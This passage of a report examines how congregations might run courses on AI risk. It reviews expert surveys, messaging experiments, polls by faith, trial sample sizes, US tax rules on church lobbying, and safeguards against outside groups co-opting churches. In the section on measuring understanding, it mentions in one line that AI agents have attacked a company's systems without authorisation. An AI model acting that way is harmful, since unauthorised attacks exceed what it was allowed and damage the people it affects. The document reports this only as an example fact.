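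Continuing support helps congregations deliver a long programme, but its effect on members' behaviour is less clear. Such support may be unnecessary when a group only wants an imam to make one announcement.

The evidence is weaker for pairing the leader with a trusted expert and for answering a doubt the audience actually has. It comes mainly from seminars in Tanzania that also had every other feature discussed here, so nobody can tell which features mattered.

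### How AI risk differs from a health risk

Specialists agree far less about the dangers of advanced AI than doctors do about the benefits of circumcision or polio drops. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the average was 16.2%, so some researchers must have given much higher figures.

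Experts also differ over which dangers matter most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose, from a list of 24 risks, the three that most concerned them for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, appeared in only 26.8% of answers, followed by centralised power at 23.5%. Some of this spread arises because the list is long and its options overlap, and experts may take a risk seriously without ranking it in their top three.

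Disagreement among experts about AI risk weakens the case for sending one trusted expert to teach beside a pastor, because the congregation would hear only one position. Two experts who disagree would be better, but the organisers would also have to tell people how common each view is. Otherwise, people could think that half the field holds a rare opinion.

AI also changes faster than most health advice. A leaflet on vegetables can stay in use for ten years. Kestin and Soares note that AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, more than a decade before forecasters had expected. Such rapid change weakens the lesson that a one-day seminar can equip a leader to teach. An imam who took a course on AI in spring could be giving out old information by autumn. Continuing support becomes more valuable, since staff who phone to encourage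 a coordinator can also correct the material. The course itself could concentrate on topics that date slowly, such as how training can give a system the wrong aim and who decides whether to release it. Organisers could cover recent events on a separate dated sheet and replace it often.

A more serious difference is that, as with climate change, there is no act by which a person can protect themselves from AI risk. Such an act was the feature that the successful programmes shared most often. A course can still teach people something without asking them to do anything, but they may have less reason to come, or to remember what they cannot use. A session could offer a smaller task, such as drafting rules for the church's own use of AI. This would give members good practice in talking about the subject, provided nobody suggests that it protects them from dangers such as an engineered pathogen.

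Organisers also have no equivalent of clinic records to show who understands AI, so they must rely on questionnaires. As a result, a group could use all the methods that worked in Tanzania without knowing whether they had failed.

Finally, a false alarm about AI could do more harm than unnecessary advice to eat fruit. A pastor who warns of a catastrophe that never comes may frighten people, win support for costly laws and lose the congregation's trust. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in the journal Nature that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. Silence also does harm if the danger is real, and even a small chance of an enormous disaster can justify a warning.

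A warning about AI risk needs to state how uncertain it is. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% thinks it probably won't happen, so a decade without one would not prove them wrong. Listeners will accept this only if they heard the 10% figure at the start. Short, confident, repeated instructions, like those from the Pakistani loudspeakers, are therefore a poor model for warnings about AI.

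### Experiments with messages about AI

Critics of extinction warnings also fear that the warnings distract people from harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A comparison group read none.

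The catastrophic headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. The rise was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference on the edge of significance after the same correction. The larger third experiment found no such drop. Participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones, whatever they had read.

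Hoes and Gilardi's study is reasonable evidence that a few alarming headlines don't crowd out other worries, but we can infer little from it about the effect of months of sermons. The study also measured what people believed AI could do, but people can believe in a danger without being able to explain it.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined which messages would get people to act. Its 1,063 American participants saw four of 18 messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. The abstract puts existential risk last "across all demographics", but the detailed results place it fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

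The method only ranks messages against one another, so it does not measure how many people each one persuades. Nobody in the study had to sign or send anything. Trippenbach and colleagues, who openly want to mobilise the public behind regulation, suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to imagine dangers unlike any they have experienced. Those explanations may be right, but ranking messages cannot test them.

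The result suggests that a talk on jobs or children would draw more people in a congregation than one on extinction, but the more popular talk would not teach them how a developer could lose control of a system. Organisers who want to cover both subjects should advertise both, because parents who came to hear about chatbots and instead heard about human extinction would have good reason to distrust the next invitation.

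A public talk at Harvard in March 2026 is the closest measured parallel to a congregational session. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

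The median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of participants gave the same answer both times. People who had previously heard a little about the subject moved furthest, by 12 points, and their confidence in their own estimates rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

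The study had no comparison group, the speaker helped to write it up, and the audience had chosen to attend. Its choice of outcome is a deeper problem, because listeners can raise their estimate of a risk without learning anything about it. Kestin and Soares interpret the rise in confidence as greater clarity, but trust in the speaker alone would have produced the same rise. Specialists disagree about AI risk, so newcomers who feel much surer after an hour may have learned less than they think.

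### Polls by faith and attendance

Practising Christians do not seem more worried about AI than other Americans. Barna's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat* reports a November 2025 survey of 1,514 adults in which 57% of practising Christians called AI a threat, the same share as among all adults. Practising Christians were also more likely to say that AI was making the world a better place (62%, compared with 53% of all adults). About 19% of them had both strong hopes and strong worries, compared with 10% of non-practising Christians and 7% of people with no faith. Barna's research director links this mixture to deeper faith, but it was about as common among younger adults, and the published figures do not separate faith from age.

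Pastors were more worried. In Barna's separate survey of 442 Protestant pastors, 72% called AI a threat. Organisers may therefore have little trouble convincing pastors that the subject matters, but only about 12% of pastors feel equipped to guide members on AI, according to Christianity Daily's *44% of Practicing Christians Use AI*.

Churchgoers are divided over whether they want to hear about AI in church. Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,200 American Protestants in September 2025. 42% said they would value a sermon applying biblical principles to AI, and 43% disagreed. Interest was 53% among people aged 30 to 49 but 33% among those over 65, who attend more often than most age groups. A weekday class might suit interested members better than a sermon to the whole congregation.

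How often people attended church made little difference. Of those who attended at least four times a month, 26% said they were not concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, compared with 31% of those who attended less often. Belief mattered more. Among people with evangelical beliefs, 67% were concerned, compared with 55% of others. But someone who worries about AI writing sermons may never have thought about people losing control of AI.

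*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that more religious members of the public were more likely to favour regulating or banning AI systems capable of having experiences. That issue is also only loosely related to catastrophic risk. None of these polls breaks down concern about losing control of AI by how often people attend religious services.

Clergy may still stay silent. Alper (2026) found in *What Political Issues Do Americans Hear About in Church?* that only 15% of regular worshippers had recently heard their clergy speak in favour of protecting the environment. Among white evangelicals, only about one in ten had heard the subject discussed at all. The survey did not cover AI.

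### Do people lack concern, knowledge or a sense that they can act?

Many Americans are worried about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were very or somewhat concerned in September that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Both Democrats and Republicans expressed worries about AI.

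However, people can be worried about something they rarely think about. When Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed five countries in June 2025, the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. AI may have moved up the ranking since.

More people have heard of AI than seem to know much about it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 96% of adults had heard at least a little about AI and about half had heard a lot, up from 26% in 2022. When asked what technology first came to mind, about three in ten named chatbots and one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction. The report on a poll of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute (2025) described the public's knowledge of AI as "broad, but not deep", and few respondents claimed an advanced understanding. Respondents rated their own knowledge, so a test might show that they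 know more or less than they claimed.

Loss of control probably needs the most explanation. Most people already understand what a criminal might do with a powerful tool, but few have heard the idea that training can produce a system with the wrong aim. This may explain part of the gap in the Quinnipiac University Poll, where 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own, though some of the 52% may have weighed both dangers. A course could start with misuse and then move on to loss of control.

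The evidence on whether people feel able to act is indirect. The Pew Research Center (2025) found that a majority of Americans want more control over how AI is used in their lives. Yet Gottfried and colleagues report that 67% have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and only 24% in the Quinnipiac University Poll had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies. Distrust of institutions is not quite the same as feeling powerless, however, and the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on almost 6,200 Americans, found most of them willing to vote against candidates over AI.

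The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares surveys from early spring and summer 2026. Views of AI's likely effect on the country hardly changed, but opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%. This difference hints that a chance to act matters, because a data centre is a visible local project that residents can oppose at a planning meeting. News coverage or fear of higher electricity bills could also explain the rise.

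This evidence suggests that people lack detailed knowledge of AI risk, and probably confidence that anyone in charge will respond, more than they lack concern. An outreach campaign that aimed mainly to raise alarm would be trying to create concern the public already has.

### How large a trial would have to be

Suppose half of a congregation's members can already answer a basic question about AI risk correctly, and organisers hope a course will raise the share to 60%. They could randomly assign some congregations to take the course now and the rest to take it six months later, then test everyone before the second group begins. Each group is called an arm of the trial.

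If researchers could assign unrelated individuals, they would need about 384 people in each arm:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

The 1.96 sets the significance level, a 5% risk of finding an effect when the course has none. The 0.84 sets the power, an 80% chance of detecting a real ten-point rise. The next bracket measures how much right-or-wrong answers vary in the two arms, and the last is the hoped-for gain.

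Members of one congregation tend to give similar answers. The intra-cluster correlation (ICC) measures this similarity, from 0 if members are no more alike than strangers to 1 if they all answer identically. The design effect is the factor by which a trial's sample must grow to compensate. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the formula as 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of people tested in each cluster, here a congregation.

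With 30 people per congregation and a correlation of 0.03, the design effect is 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.03 = 1.87. The trial then needs about 718 people in each arm, or 24 congregations per arm and 48 in total. Recruiting that many is feasible but not easy. The South Carolina researchers took seven months to recruit 59 churches.

The correlation is a guess because it has not yet been measured. Values from 0.01 to 0.10 are typical when trials assign whole clinical sites or teaching programmes for health workers. At 0.10, this trial would need 50 congregations in each arm. In the Dallas diabetes trial, the correlation was twice what the designers had assumed. A similar doubling here would raise the requirement from 24 congregations in each arm to about 36. At a correlation of 0.03, the trial would still need 18 congregations in each arm if it enrolled 60 people per congregation instead of 30.

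*Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* suggests adding clusters when a trial is small, and taking care when their sizes vary. Organisers should also expect people to drop out. To finish with 30 people, a congregation would have to start with about 35 if 85% completed follow-up, as in the original Body and Soul trial, or 56 if 54% did, as in the 2006 trial. Small congregations may not have that many volunteers, so organisers should check in advance. The planners of a trial in Nigerian churches, described in *Comparative effectiveness of congregation- versus clinic-based approach*, used records of infant baptisms to estimate how many pregnant women they could recruit from each church.

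A trial of continuing support would have to be much bigger. If the course alone brought the share of correct answers to 55% and regular calls to the coordinator raised it to 60%, detecting that difference would take about 96 congregations in each arm. A first trial should therefore probably test whether the course teaches anything.

### Measuring understanding without rewarding alarm

A frightened audience would have counted as a success in the Harvard survey. A better true-or-false test would have as many statements with reassuring correct answers as with worrying ones. For example, it could include the true statement that AI agents have attacked a company's systems without authorisation, and the false statement that most AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the chance of extinction above 50%. Someone who always chose the more frightening answer would get half the statements right, no better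 than guessing.

Researchers could also ask how sure people are of each answer and penalise misplaced confidence. The Brier score does this by squaring the difference between the probability a person gives that a statement is true and the actual answer, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A member who is 90% sure that a statement is true gets a penalty of 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false. A member who says 50% gets a penalty of 0.25 either way, so admitting uncertainty is penalised less than being confidently wrong.

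Multiple-choice questions cannot show whether people can explain an idea. Congregation members could instead sort short stories by whether they describe misuse, loss of human control or concentrated power, then write the best reason to worry about one of these risks and the best reason to doubt it. Graders who did not know which congregations had taken the course would mark the answers. The questions need testing first. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* recounts how AI Impacts, a research group, ran what it called a "casual little survey" of how Americans respond to arguments about AI risk, and found the results so confusing that it ran four versions.

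Researchers should still record how worried people are, but count neither a rise nor a fall as success. A member who arrived convinced that AI would end the world within a year might reasonably leave less afraid. Researchers should also ask about distress and about trust in the congregation's leader, to detect whether the course backfired. Someone other than the teacher should give the test, to reduce the pressure to please. A second test six months later would show how much people remembered, but only if the comparison congregations had not taken the course by then.

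## What carries over to taking part in AI governance

A group can help people take part in AI governance by showing them who makes the decisions, explaining the choices and leaving them to form their own view. This differs from recruiting, where the group has already chosen a position and wants more people to support it. The two can be hard to tell apart because both kinds of group may end a course by getting members to write letters. The difference becomes clear when a member wants to write against the group's position, since a group that is there to help would still tell her where to send the letter.

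Health trials provide little evidence about either activity. The researchers decided beforehand which action was right and counted a programme as a success when more people took it. In AI governance, a member who studies a bill and opposes it has taken part as fully as one who supports it. A member who thinks about it and decides she has nothing to tell a regulator has also taken part fully, but a count of letters would not include her. The trials are also a poor guide to recruitment. A Tanzanian man who accepted circumcision lowered his own risk of HIV, whereas someone who writes in favour of a licensing law gets no such personal benefit. Research on religion and politics is more relevant.

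### Skills learned in church

Brady, Verba and Schlozman (1995), in *Beyond SES*, argued that people need time, money and civic skills to take part in politics. They used "civic skills" to mean the ability to communicate and organise, which adults develop at work, in voluntary organisations, and in churches and synagogues. Someone whose job never involves running a meeting may learn to run one on a church committee, and can then use that skill at a public hearing. In their analysis, these resources strongly predicted political activity.

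Beyerlein cites other studies with similar findings, in which people who wrote letters, made decisions at meetings or chaired meetings in their congregations were more politically active. But people who volunteer to chair a church meeting might have been politically active anyway. Brady and his colleagues used a statistical method designed to reduce this problem, though it depends on assumptions that can't be fully checked against the data.

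The type of church may matter too. Campbell recounts in *Acts of Faith* that Verba, Schlozman and Brady thought hierarchical churches, such as the Catholic Church, gave members fewer chances to develop these skills. *Religious Engagement, Civic Skills, and Political Participation In Latin America* tested the idea with survey data from 18 countries. Protestant churches did offer more activities that build skills, but Catholics who were involved in their churches were more likely to take political action. More practice at church therefore does not always mean more political activity.

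If the theory is right, how a congregation runs an AI course could matter as much as what the course teaches. Members who invite the speakers, chair the discussion and draft a comment together would practise skills they could use on any subject, which they would not do by listening to a visiting expert for four weeks.

### Sermons and political action

Sermons might also lead people into politics, but this is hard to establish because people choose their churches, and a politically active church may attract people who are already politically active. McClendon and Riedl therefore ran an experiment in Nairobi, reported in *Religion as a stimulant of political participation* (2015). Their *Using Sermons to Study Religions’ Influence on Political Behavior* (2021) explains the general approach. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to a religion, but they can bring one part of it, such as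 a sermon, into a laboratory and randomly choose who hears it.

The Kenyan work became part of a larger project that also covered Uganda and Zambia and combined laboratory experiments with surveys, focus groups and case comparisons. According to the summary of the data for the resulting book, *From Pews to Politics*, sermons can influence how much and in what ways people take part in politics. In a talk about the project, Riedl (2018) said that a sermon can do this without mentioning politics, because listeners learn from it what causes events and whether change is possible.

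Sperber, McClendon and Kaaba (2021) tested a related idea in a Zambian pilot study that comes closer to a church course, *Estimating the Effect of Christian Messages on Civic Engagement*. They randomly assigned volunteers aged 18 to 35 to one-off workshops that all taught the same basic civics. Half the workshops ended with recorded Christian messages about the duty to sacrifice for the common good, and half with recorded Christian messages about the power of faith to change the world. People who heard about the power of faith became more willing to join a peaceful protest and to reject political violence. The messages about sacrifice had no effect on participation.

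If this is right, a course that showed members a case in which public comments changed a rule might achieve more than one that told them they had a duty to write, because many Americans seem to doubt that anyone in charge of AI will listen to them. But the Zambian study measured what people said they were willing to do, and a review by Sarkar and Coppock (2026), *The Effects of Religious Messages and Endorsements on Political Attitudes*, lists the version published in 2022 among studies with null findings. The difference between the two messages needs testing again before anyone builds a course on it.

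Sarkar and Coppock reanalysed the original data from 43 experiments on religion and political attitudes. On average, a religious message moved opinion by one percentage point in the intended direction, compared with no message or an unrelated one. A religious message did one point better than a similar secular one, and a religious leader's endorsement of a policy also moved opinion by one point. Each estimate has a standard error of one point, so each true average effect could easily be zero and is unlikely to be more than about three points. Religious people responded no more strongly than others.

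Estimates of a religious message's effect varied widely around the averages, from a 31-point gain to a 14-point loss, although chance accounts for some of that spread. Most of the experiments also used brief messages, which cannot reproduce the effect of years of listening to the same pastor. Even so, a group seeking support for an AI law through clergy endorsements has little reason to expect them to be very persuasive, and the clergy would risk their members' trust by giving them. Because the review covers attitudes, it cannot show whether clergy can encourage people to act on opinions they already hold.

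### Five ways to take part

For *Resilience, Religion and Robots*, Fenton and Shannahan (2026) interviewed 28 British religious leaders from all the major faiths. The leaders generally agreed that religious groups should educate themselves and work together to have a say in AI policy and regulation. Almost none trusted large technology companies to put the public's interests before profit. What ordinary members can do depends on who is making the decision.

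Submitting a public comment is the easiest way to reach a regulator. In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what should go into a national AI plan, and more than 10,000 people and organisations replied. An agency does not have to follow the majority, so a comment from a hospital chaplain who has watched patients confide in chatbots can be more useful than a hundred copies of a form letter. Many people in a congregation have experience of that kind.

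Members can also contact their legislators. In September 2026, Catholic bishops went to Congress on behalf of their Church to ask for AI safety rules. A parishioner who writes to her representative speaks only for herself, but she is a voter in that district.

In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people chosen by lottery question experts and make recommendations. Belgium brought together 60 people for an assembly on AI in 2024, while it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. A congregation can ask a government to hold an assembly and encourage members who are invited to accept, but it cannot send delegates, because the lottery decides who attends.

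Local decisions on data centres give residents the most direct influence. In August 2025, after crowded public meetings, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against bringing Project Blue, a huge proposed data centre, into the city. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits. These disputes are mostly about water, electricity and noise. A council can decide what a company builds on a piece of land, but not how the company trains its AI systems or tests them for dangerous abilities.

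Religious orders and pension funds that own shares in a company can put resolutions to its annual meeting. In 2019 the Sisters of St Joseph of Brentwood, a Catholic order in New York State, led a resolution asking Amazon to stop selling its facial recognition system to governments until the board had established that the system did not threaten civil rights. The resolution won about 2% of the vote. Such a resolution can still force a company to answer in public, but an order that sold its shares under investment rules like the American bishops' could no longer file one or vote on it.

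### What US tax law allows

American churches pay no federal income tax, and donors can usually deduct their gifts. In return, churches must limit their lobbying and stay out of election campaigns. According to the Internal Revenue Service's *Tax Guide for Churches & Religious Organizations* (2015), lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of a church's activities. The agency sets no fixed percentage and considers all the circumstances, including the money spent on lobbying and the hours that staff and volunteers give to it. A church that lobbies too much can lose its exemption.

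A church is lobbying if it contacts legislators to support or oppose legislation, or urges the public to do so. Legislation includes bills in Congress and state legislatures, measures before a local council, and referendums. It does not include the actions of executive or administrative bodies, so a church can send a regulator its views on a proposed AI rule without using its lobbying allowance. Educational meetings about public policy don't count as lobbying either. For a data centre, a council's vote on an ordinance to rezone land probably counts as legislation, but a permit from a state environmental agency probably does not.

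Lobbying law therefore only partly matches the difference between helping and recruiting. A class on the arguments for and against an AI bill is education, while asking everyone to write in support of the bill is lobbying. But a church can press its members to send identical comments to a regulator without lobbying, and an outside group could use a congregation this way without breaking any tax rule.

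The rule on elections is stricter. The Johnson Amendment of 1954 bars churches and other charities from supporting or opposing any candidate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement* (2026), the IRS considers a church to have broken this rule if its minister endorses a candidate at an official church function or in a church publication. The agency has enforced the rule lightly. In 2008, more than 30 churches openly defied it to provoke a test case, and the IRS investigated one of them, then dropped the matter.

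In August 2024 two churches and two religious nonprofits, including the National Religious Broadcasters, sued to overturn the rule. The government defended it at first but changed sides after President Trump took office, and on 7 July 2025 the IRS and the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a settlement. They wrote in their filing, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *IRS Says Religious Groups Can Discuss Politics During Services*, that the amendment "does not reach speech by a house of worship to its congregation" about elections when the speech is part of religious services, goes through the usual channels and discusses politics from a religious perspective. The settlement would have stopped the IRS from enforcing the rule against the two churches in the case, but it would not have changed the law for any others.

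On 31 March 2026 a federal judge in Texas dismissed the case. He held that two federal statutes limiting courts' power to block tax enforcement in advance barred him from approving the settlement. He did not decide whether the Johnson Amendment is constitutional. Three days later the U.S. Treasury announced that it would issue new guidance for religious organisations. The plaintiffs appealed, and on 21 September the Justice Department also asked the appeals court to reverse the dismissal. The court had not ruled by 1 October, according to Brumley (2026), in *Battle over Johnson Amendment continues in court*. Da Silva (2026), writing for the broadcasters in *DOJ Asks Fifth Circuit to Revive NRB's Johnson Amendment Case*, says the appeal concerns only whether the judge was right to dismiss the case. Even a victory might therefore not settle much.

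The Johnson Amendment still applies to churches, although the government has said it reads the rule narrowly. A pastor who praised a candidate for supporting AI regulation would be relying on that reading, which a later administration could abandon.

In a September 2025 survey covered in Christianity Daily's *More Than 9 in 10 Protestant Pastors Reject Political Endorsements*, 93% of Protestant pastors said they would not endorse candidates during services even if the IRS allowed it. Most of the public also opposes church endorsements. In the Pew Research Center's *Most Americans think churches should not endorse political candidates* (2026), 79% of adults said churches should not back one candidate over another. According to the National Catholic Reporter, 66% in the same survey wanted houses of worship to keep out of political matters altogether.

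Many clergy have also kept their politics private. Alper found that 44% of regular worshippers did not know which party their clergy favoured, and another 27% thought their clergy were politically mixed. A pastor known for this is well placed to host a discussion among members who disagree about AI, but could lose that advantage by endorsing a single bill.

### Safeguards against co-optation

Researchers have not tested which safeguards stop an outside group from using a congregation for its own ends. But the earlier cases suggest some, mostly through what happened when those safeguards were missing.

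The CIA's sham vaccination campaign shows why members should know who is paying and what the payer expects in return. They may need more than the donor's name. If a group's grant depends on how many letters it generates, for example, members need to know that too. The information also has to reach them. The Institute for Security and Technology's web page on the aims of its AI project for churches and mosques names its partner organisation but not the project's funder, the Future of Life Institute. A pastor who read only that page would not learn that the money comes from a group that campaigns on AI.

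The congregation should control the agenda and be able to change the subject as well as the wording. In Tanzania, researchers chose the subject. That was easier to defend for a medical operation of proven benefit than it would be for a disputed law. Governments can overreach in the same way. Fenton and Shannahan warn that the British government's plan to "embed" religious groups in its emergency planning seems to assume that officials will direct them. Religious groups might then stay away for fear of seeming to collude with government policy.

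The programme should include serious disagreement among experts, because an attempt to hide it can become public later, as Francis Collins's email did. The congregation should also help choose who presents the dissenting view, much as Kano sent its own delegates to watch the vaccine tests.

Everyone involved must be free to refuse, individual members as well as the pastor, because a pastor who has agreed to a programme can pressure members without intending to. The Tanzanian family planning seminars raised a similar worry.

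Finally, someone other than the organisers should judge the results. When members of the team that trained Nigerian imams wrote about their programme, they left out how many households still refused the vaccine, a figure an outside evaluator would be more likely to ask for.

### A four-week course

Suppose an AI safety group offers a church a free course over four Wednesday evenings. The first three sessions cover misuse, loss of control and concentrated power. At the fourth, church members write to their senators in support of a bill to license AI developers. The group believes the bill would save lives.

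| Safeguard | The group's first offer | What the church could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed funding | The group's name on the flyer | The donors' names, and what the grant counts as success |
| Control of the agenda | Four finished lessons and a sermon outline | A committee of members that can replace or rewrite any lesson |
| Serious disagreement | One speaker, from the group | A second speaker, chosen by the church, who disagrees |
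| Freedom to refuse | A form letter that everyone signs together | Blank paper, written at home, with no list of who wrote |
| Outside evaluation | A feedback form that the group collects | Tests set by a university, which publishes the results |

Control of the agenda is likely to cause the most trouble. The committee may want to spend two of the four evenings on children and chatbots, and the group may feel this wastes a chance to discuss a more serious risk. The group can argue its case to the committee and withdraw if it loses. If it agrees to the change and then has its speaker talk about extinction anyway, the church should end the course.

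The second speaker should address the bill as well as the risk. Someone can believe advanced AI is very dangerous and still think licensing would protect the largest companies from competition. A debate only about whether AI is dangerous would leave members thinking that anyone worried about AI must support the bill.

The tax question also applies to the fourth evening. Urging members to support the bill is lobbying, though one evening is unlikely to be a substantial part of the church's activities for the year. Explaining the bill and telling members how to reach their senators, whatever their view of it, is much closer to education. The committee could avoid the problem by choosing a regulator's open consultation instead, but it should still drop the form letter.

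Suppose 40 people attend the course and 12 of them write, 11 in favour of the bill. The evaluator cannot tell whether the course was fair, because those 11 may have heard both sides and found one more convincing. Asking all 40 for the best argument against their own view would help. If most supporters of the bill couldn't give one, the second speaker probably made little impression or came too late.

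Even the revised course leaves some problems. The group still chose AI as the topic, when the church might have preferred help with something else. The group might tell a senator that 50 churches have taken its course and imply that all of them support a bill, so the agreement should forbid it to use the church's name without asking. A small church may not have enough volunteers, as was true of many of the Body and Soul churches. No single church could pay for an outside evaluation, so the group would have to fund one across a sample of churches and give up any right to block publication.

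### If the risk is urgent

Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe within a few years may think there is no time for committees or for a second speaker who argues that the risk is low, just as a fire warden wouldn't invite someone to argue that the building is safe.

The warden, however, can point to the smoke, and people know what to do when they see it. Specialists disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is and about which laws would prevent one. The safeguards also take less time than the objection suggests. Finding a second speaker and forming a committee might take a few weeks, whereas Kano took about a year to resume polio vaccination after trust broke down. A group loses little by giving up religious endorsements, since they move political opinion by only about a point on average.

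The objection is stronger when a legislature is about to vote. A group that needs letters by Friday can ask for them openly, under its own name, but it should not present the request as a course. Religious people can respond to an open request like anyone else.

### People who belong to no congregation

Most American adults do not attend services regularly, so a programme run only through congregations would miss them. If regulators heard mainly from churches, they might mistake the views of churchgoers for those of the public. They would also hear more from some religious groups than from others. Fenton and Shannahan expect large, established faiths to take a more active part in debates on AI policy because they have more money and staff.

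This is a good reason not to rely on congregations alone, but they are still worth including because churches reach many poorer and Black Americans, who may have fewer chances to practise civic skills at work and whom regulators may seldom hear from. Libraries, trade unions and colleges could offer the same course to other people with little change if the religious material is separate from the lessons on AI. A government that wants to know what the whole public thinks would do better with a citizens' assembly, whose organisers can choose members by lottery from both believers and non-believers.
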